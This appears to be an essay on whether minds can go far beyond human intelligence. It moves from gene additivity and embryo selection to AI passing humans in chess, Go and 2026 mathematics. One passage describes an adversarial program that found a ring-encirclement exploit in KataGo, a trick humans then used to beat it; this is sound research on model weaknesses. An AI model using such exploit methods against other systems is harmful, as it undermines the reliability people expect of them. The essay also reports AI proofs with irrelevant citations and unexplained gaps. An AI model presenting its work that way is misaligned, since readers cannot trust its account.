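About 100 billion people have ever lived. If each had flipped 20,000 coins, the luckiest would have had around 10,470 heads, which is less than seven standard deviations above the mean and barely more than half. The chance of one person getting all 20,000 heads is about one in 10^6,020.

Few people take the figure of 141 literally. It depends heavily on how common the variants are, and Hsu thinks most are harmful and fairly rare. In one of his examples, an average person has 1,000 harmful variants and someone three standard deviations above average has 900. Removing all 1,000 would then raise intelligence by 30 standard deviations, not 141. This would still be 450 IQ points, but no test could measure such a score, because IQ scores only show how people compare with one another.

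A more serious problem is that the effects of genetic variants may not keep adding up. The same calculation for height would give a person about ten metres taller than average, whose heart and bones could not support their body. Hsu gives good reasons to think the effects roughly add up among people alive today. For example, rare variants seldom occur together, so their interactions account for little of the difference between people. But nobody has a genome close to the ideal one, so we don't know whether the effects would still add up in such a genome.

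Variants that affect intelligence may also affect other traits. *Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning* (2025) compared siblings with different genetic risks of psychiatric conditions. Those with more of the variants linked to autism had slightly higher cognitive ability at 16, by about 1.4 IQ points for each standard deviation of genetic risk. No other condition's link remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so this is at most a hint of a trade-off.

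*Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* (2025) found even less sign of one. It used *polygenic scores*, which add up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. People three standard deviations above the mean on these scores did one to two standard deviations better than average in cognitive tests and education as adults, with almost no difference in behaviour problems. The relationship was linear even at the extremes. This supports Hsu, but only within the range of scores that people already have.

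Hsu also makes a more modest claim, that some possible person would be as far above John von Neumann as von Neumann was above an ordinary person. Hsu guesses that von Neumann, a mathematician whose speed of thought astonished even Nobel Prize winners, was six standard deviations above the mean. Twelve standard deviations would correspond to about 10,850 heads in 20,000 coin flips. This claim requires the effects to keep adding up over only about twice the range we have seen, rather than twenty times.

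### Maize and racehorses

Plant and animal breeders have tested this kind of reasoning on other traits. A maize experiment begun in the 1890s has produced strains with very high and very low oil content. After more than 100 generations, the difference between them was 32 times the original standard deviation, and breeders were still making progress. Hsu's other example is that wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farmed ones lay almost one a day.

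Breeders have had less success in making racehorses faster. Secretariat set the Kentucky Derby record in 1973, and no horse beat it in the next fifty years, though the prize for winning is enormous. In 2008 the biologist Mark Denny found that winning speeds in the big American races had levelled off decades earlier.

The difference may be that a seed can just store more oil, while a faster horse needs a heart, lungs, muscles and bones that can bear the extra strain. Thinking is probably more like running, since it depends on many parts of the brain working together. If so, breeding people for intelligence would raise it at first, but the gains would eventually stop. But thoroughbreds had been bred for speed for more than two centuries before their times stopped improving, and nobody has ever bred people for intelligence in this way.

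### Choosing the best of ten embryos

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much parents could raise their child's expected IQ by choosing between embryos. A couple would create several embryos through IVF, test the DNA of each, and implant the one with the highest predicted IQ. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that these predictions would vary between siblings with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. On average, the best of ten draws from a bell curve is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. Choosing the best of 100 would raise the gain to about 19 points, so ten times as many embryos would add only about seven more.

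Much larger gains might come from repeating the process. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) describes how scientists would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and select again. Each round might take six months or less, instead of a human generation. Ten rounds of 11.5 points each would total 115, but in practice the gains would shrink as the useful variation ran out.

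The weak point of the 11.5-point estimate is that it requires a genetic test that accounts for about half of all differences in IQ. Existing tests are far less accurate. With the genetic scores available in 2019, the expected gain was about 2.5 points. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, a critic of the idea, calculates in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 6 points. He points out that a person's score typically changes by 8 points if they retake an IQ test a month later.

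Companies now sell embryo selection based on predicted IQ. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports that one company projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos. If this is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the gain over an embryo chosen at random would be about half that, or 7 points. Porneso's *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026) reports that professional organizations have called the companies' promises premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided.

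Even with a perfect test, a single round of selection would reveal little about the room above humans, because it only chooses between children the parents could have had anyway. Editing DNA could go further. *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), by advocates of genetic enhancement, claims that with a million genomes from people with known IQ scores and 300 edits, scientists could give a child a greater predisposition to genius than anyone has ever had. This assumes, as Hsu's argument does, that the effects of genetic variants keep adding up in genomes unlike any that exist.

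### Better brains and other designs

It would be a remarkable coincidence if the most intelligent person so far had the best brain that human genes could produce. Each of us carries many slightly harmful mutations that natural selection hasn't removed yet. Bostrom has suggested that scientists might one day correct them. This would easily pass the test he proposed with Sandberg, because we can explain why evolution hasn't already corrected them. So there is good evidence that people could be somewhat more intelligent than anyone who has lived. The evidence that they could be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees is much weaker, because it depends on the effects of genes continuing to add up far outside the range anyone has observed.

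None of this puts a limit on minds that aren't made of neurons. Even if breeders have found the top speed of a horse, that doesn't limit the speed of a motorcycle. And even if thousands of improvements to the human genome were still possible, that wouldn't prove that a computer could outthink us.

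## What happened where machines passed the best humans?

Computers have already passed the best humans at several kinds of thinking, so we can test each view against the results. Yudkowsky's diagram puts the village idiot almost next to Einstein, which suggests that a machine as good as a weak human should soon pass the strongest one and keep going. If people are near the limit of what intelligence can achieve, machines should slow down around the level of the best humans. If intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, machines should pass us at some things while staying behind at others, perhaps even within one subject.

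### How long machines took to cross the human range

Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts have tried to date when machines first played like a human beginner and when they passed the best human. For chess, the group's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives 1957 and 2006, 49 years apart. The later date is when a program's rating first exceeded the highest human rating. Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't show who is stronger overall.

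AI took about 38 years to cross the range of human skill in draughts, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*. That estimate runs from 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated a program on television, to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with Marion Tinsley before illness forced him to withdraw. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that crossing the range in Go took more than 30 years. Programs were already better than beginners by 1987, but none beat the world's top-ranked player until AlphaGo in 2017.

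Machines crossed the human range much more quickly in image recognition. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belongs to. Five untrained people tried this for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), and their median score was 81 percent. A neural network beat that in 2012 with 85 percent. Three years later another network scored 95.5 percent, slightly more than the 94.9 percent of a researcher who had studied the categories. Hardly anyone practises this task, so machines might have taken longer to beat someone who had trained for it seriously.

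In programming contests, AI also went from average to outscoring the best human team in only a few years. In early 2022 Google DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the average contestant. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university contest, where the best human team solved 11.

Only five years ago, AI systems struggled with math word problems for young schoolchildren, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports that high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but that by the end of 2025 AI could solve problems intended for top experts. In 2026 it began solving famous problems that no mathematician had been able to solve.

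| Task | Level at the start | Year machines passed the best humans | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | 1994 | 38 |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| Image recognition | Untrained adult, 2012 | 2015 | 3 |
| Programming contests | Average contestant, 2022 | 2025 | About 3½ |
| Solving mathematical problems | Young schoolchild, about 2021 | 2026 | About 5 |

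The games are evidence against a narrow human range, while the other tasks seem to support one. But the number of years machines took to cross the range is a poor measure of its width, because companies now spend far more on AI. If computers doubled in power every two years, chess programs had about 24 million times as much computing power in 2006 as in 1957. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate for AI today, a 100,000-fold increase takes five years. It would have taken 33 years at the older pace. The comparison is rough, since the newer figure includes better algorithms and the older one doesn't. Still, machines may have crossed the human range in mathematics so quickly mainly because AI development was faster, not because the range was narrow.

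### Why the games took decades

Machines can take half a century to get from the level of a weak human player to that of a strong one, which is odd if human brains are nearly identical. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* offers part of the explanation. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it much worse, even if the machine was hard to design and adding a random part wouldn't improve it. Everyone carries some harmful mutations, so two people can have the same basic brain and very different abilities. Scores on the Putnam, a mathematics contest for American and Canadian students, vary widely. In one year, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

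Scott Alexander discusses this and several other explanations in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). One is that our brains evolved for other things and can play chess only in a roundabout way. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it only runs Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it is very slow however powerful the computer is. Some people may have better access to the brain's underlying computing power.

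Alexander saw that this doesn't explain driving, which uses eyesight and coordination in much the same way our ancestors used them. In 2017 self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. He suggested that they were superhuman at some parts of driving, such as reacting quickly, and subhuman at others, such as coping with ice. But he was still surprised that the average so often fell within the human range.

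One of his readers pointed out in reply that people only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance. Nobody measures how long it took computers to cross the human range in arithmetic, because computers were far ahead almost from the start. A list of famous contests will therefore make the human range look wider than it usually is.

Another reader pointed out that early chess programs examined every possible sequence of moves. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking one move further ahead takes about 35 times as much computing. If computers double in power every two years, that increase takes about ten years. A standard method of skipping hopeless lines halves the time, but progress is still slow. So the width of the human range can depend on the method a machine uses.

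Finally, Alexander suggests that the range of human intelligence really is enormous. On an imaginary scale where a mouse scores 10 and a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot might score 50 and Einstein 200. This contradicts Yudkowsky's diagram, but Alexander realized that it also supports the gradient view. If evolution could raise intelligence so far in a few million years, it may be easy to increase once the basic design exists.

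### Chess and Go above the human level

Chess programs kept improving at about the same rate after they passed the best humans. In ratings collected by AI Impacts, they gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, while they were inside the human range, and about 47 points a year over the next 14 years.

The highest chess rating any human has reached is 2,882, set by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. The best program was rated 3,558 in July 2020. With that 676-point gap, Carlsen at his peak could expect about two points from 100 games, for example from four draws and 96 losses. The Computer Chess Rating Lists rated Stockfish at roughly 3,650 in 2025, and he could expect about one point from 100 games against it. These figures are only approximate, because programs now get their ratings almost entirely from games against other programs.

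Chess programs may have little room left to improve, however. In 2020 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues ran many games between copies of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It drew 88 percent of them when it had one second per move and 98 percent when it had a minute. The main championship for chess programs uses lopsided openings because otherwise nearly every game would be a draw. Frequent draws could also occur because both players have the same blind spots. But if perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, today's programs probably play almost perfectly.

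The distance from a beginner to Carlsen is about 2,100 rating points, roughly three times the distance from Carlsen to the best programs. The best human players are therefore fairly near the top of the scale in chess, but they still lose almost every game against those programs.

Go seems to have had more room for improvement beyond the best humans. Grace notes that in October 2017 a new version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top player in May. On the chess rating scale, that would be a gain of about 360 points in five months.

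Go programs also had a strange weakness. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to find flaws in KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. It learned to let KataGo's stones form a ring and then surround them, a threat KataGo did not respond to until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help. This is the kind of mistake that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect from strange intelligence, and it shows that a mind can be far better than us at a game on average without being better in every situation.

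### Mathematics in 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. With four points, for example, five of the six pairs can be. He thought the number of such pairs could grow only barely faster than the number of points, but the model found arrangements in which it grows decidedly faster. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. The proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and people substantially improved on it within weeks.

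On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI considered 63 percent of the problems fully solved and another 27 percent solved in special cases. One paper contains the first real progress in generations on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below any number *x*. The October result limits the error in this estimate to roughly *x* to the power 7/8. There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24, so the estimate could be wrong by about 5 percent. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the power drops to 1/2 and the possible error to about one part in ten billion.

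On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) says this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the proof and confirmed that every step was valid. Alpöge did much of the thinking. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he guided the search, starting from a simpler version of the problem, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

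Two other results concern what computers can do quickly. Suppose you want to divide the guests at a party between two rooms so that as many pairs of enemies as possible are apart. A known fast method always separates at least 87.8 percent as many pairs as the best division. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast way to do it would give fast ways to solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. OpenAI's October papers included a proof of the conjecture.

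The other result is known as VP ≠ VNP. A table can show which of 20 workers can do which of 20 jobs. The number of ways to give every worker a suitable job is called the table's *permanent*, and counting them directly means considering about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements. Subtracting half of the arrangements instead of adding them gives the *determinant*, which a shortcut can compute in a few thousand steps. On 23 November Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, released a proof that the permanent has no such shortcut using only additions and multiplications. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) explains that computer scientists had regarded this problem since the 1970s as a warm-up for their most famous open question.

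Both results also support the limited-returns view, because they set limits for every mind, including machines. Walsh had argued that for some problems even good approximate answers are too hard to find. The Unique Games proof supports him if NP-hard problems have no fast solutions, which nobody has proved.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tried to measure the whole wave by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in the previous six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record was four in a year. If people had been close to the limit of what any mind can do in mathematics, this should not have happened.

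### Better thinking or just more of it

Defenders of the threshold view could say that the machines only did what people would have done eventually, and there is some evidence for this. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) described mathematicians who used AI to do in a day what would once have taken weeks or months, which sounds like greater speed. Some of OpenAI's successes may also be due to the large number of problems it tried. It gave its model about 4,000 problems before October, so the 372 successes are about 9 percent. When it announced ten earlier results, its researcher Noam Brown said that it had tried other major problems "without success", according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

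Although the success rate was low, it is still hard to explain the typical result as extra hours of ordinary thinking. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the model wrote between 1 and 20 million tokens for each result, and a token is about three-quarters of a word. Someone who wrote 1,000 words of mathematics an hour, full time, would need between four and a half months and seven and a half years to write as much. People do much of their thinking without writing it down, but specialists had spent far longer than that on many of these problems and failed. The paper on the Riemann hypothesis may have taken much more computing than the other results, because OpenAI says that it didn't come from its standard procedure.

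The models also did not mainly search for counterexamples, where quickly trying many possibilities helps most. In djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

A large part of the advantage may be knowledge. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says that he found his favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometrical object with another from a different field, in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. The October paper on the Riemann hypothesis describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. A model that has read nearly everything can match an idea from one field to a problem in another, while most mathematicians know only a few fields well. Deutsch would rightly call this a difference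 in knowledge, but no person has time to read everything.

The Unique Games proof is harder to explain in this way. Proofs of this kind depend on a *code*, a way of writing out an answer so repetitively that checking a few random places will reveal a mistake. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, read the paper on the night it came out. In messages that her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" unlike the two that specialists normally use, and called it "some alien craziness". She still thought that a proof with a more natural code might exist. This was one expert's first reaction, but she would probably have recognized the idea if it were familiar.

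So the mathematics of 2026 seems to show better thinking as well as more of it, but not a kind of thinking that people could never do. Another century of human work might have produced the same code, though nobody can test that now.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Proofs don't require experiments, so they provide little evidence about fields where people have to try things and wait for results. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one such field in *TasteVal*, which uses eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model or human expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, but the same coding program ran the experiments for everyone, so differences in programming speed didn't affect the results.

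Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, so it would need about 43 hours of computing to learn what the best expert learned from 100 hours. They found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models would have been less than a third as efficient as the best experts at the end of 2025 and passed them within a year.

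This weakens one argument for the limited-returns view, because better choices reduced the need for experiments. But experiments in AI research are unusually quick and tidy.

### Can people understand what the machines found?

Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to teach four top grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero. The program turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, and the researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that distinguished its chosen line of play from worse ones. They kept only patterns that were rare in human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. The grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the patterns, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the second set.

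This is encouraging for Deutsch, since it shows that some superhuman skill consists of ideas people can learn. But the study tested only four players, and Schut and colleagues had excluded the ideas that were hardest to teach.

The evidence from Go covers many more players. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. The quality of these moves changed little for decades, then improved noticeably after AlphaGo appeared. Professionals have learned from the programs but are still far behind them.

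In mathematics, human understanding is further behind for now. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote that people had understood almost none of the proofs. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she needed AI to read it. When she asked the AI to state two central claims clearly, it pieced them together from passages all over the paper. She thought people could learn a lot "from the aliens".

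The Riemann proof is a more extreme case. We now know that the hypothesis is true but have very little idea why. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to write a version for human readers and gave up after more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician who read one page an hour, 2,000 hours a year, would need more than 125 years to read them.

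In *The Industrialization of Noise*, Lipton (2026) thinks this misses the purpose of mathematics. In a famous paper nearly fifty years ago, he and two colleagues argued that a proof becomes part of mathematics when people discuss it, criticize it and absorb its ideas. He regards OpenAI's October papers as pollution because there are too many for people to read and understand. This is a strong objection to how OpenAI released the papers, but a weaker argument about intelligence, since a proof that people can't follow may still have taken great intelligence to find.

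Nobody knows yet whether the Riemann proof is beyond human understanding. Computers often produce proofs much longer than necessary, and someone may find a proof of only 100 pages. If the shortest proof runs to thousands of pages that make sense only together, it will be the first clear example of the kind of truth Deutsch thinks doesn't exist, one that no human could understand.

### Where progress was patchy

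The prediction of patchy progress has held up well. It appears in the title of Epoch AI's interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 unsolved Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty and gave each of five AI systems $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent, or about two. Models of the same generation have proved century-old conjectures, yet this one failed at nearly every problem on the list. People hadn't solved any of the problems either, so the low score is a weakness only by the new standard that AI's successes have set.

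The Unique Games paper is uneven in a way no human paper would be, because anyone capable of inventing its code could also explain it and would know which earlier work was relevant. Moshkovitz complained that the paper's citations were often irrelevant, and that it relied on earlier results without explaining how it got around proofs that those results couldn't work.

The predicted stall at the human level didn't happen in chess, Go or mathematics. It remains possible in forecasting, where machines have only just matched the best people. Mathematics may also have been an unusually easy case, because a computer can confirm that a proof is right even if the paper explains it badly. Most work has no such check, so weaknesses such as poor explanation matter more. They did when Epoch AI gave the best models its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.
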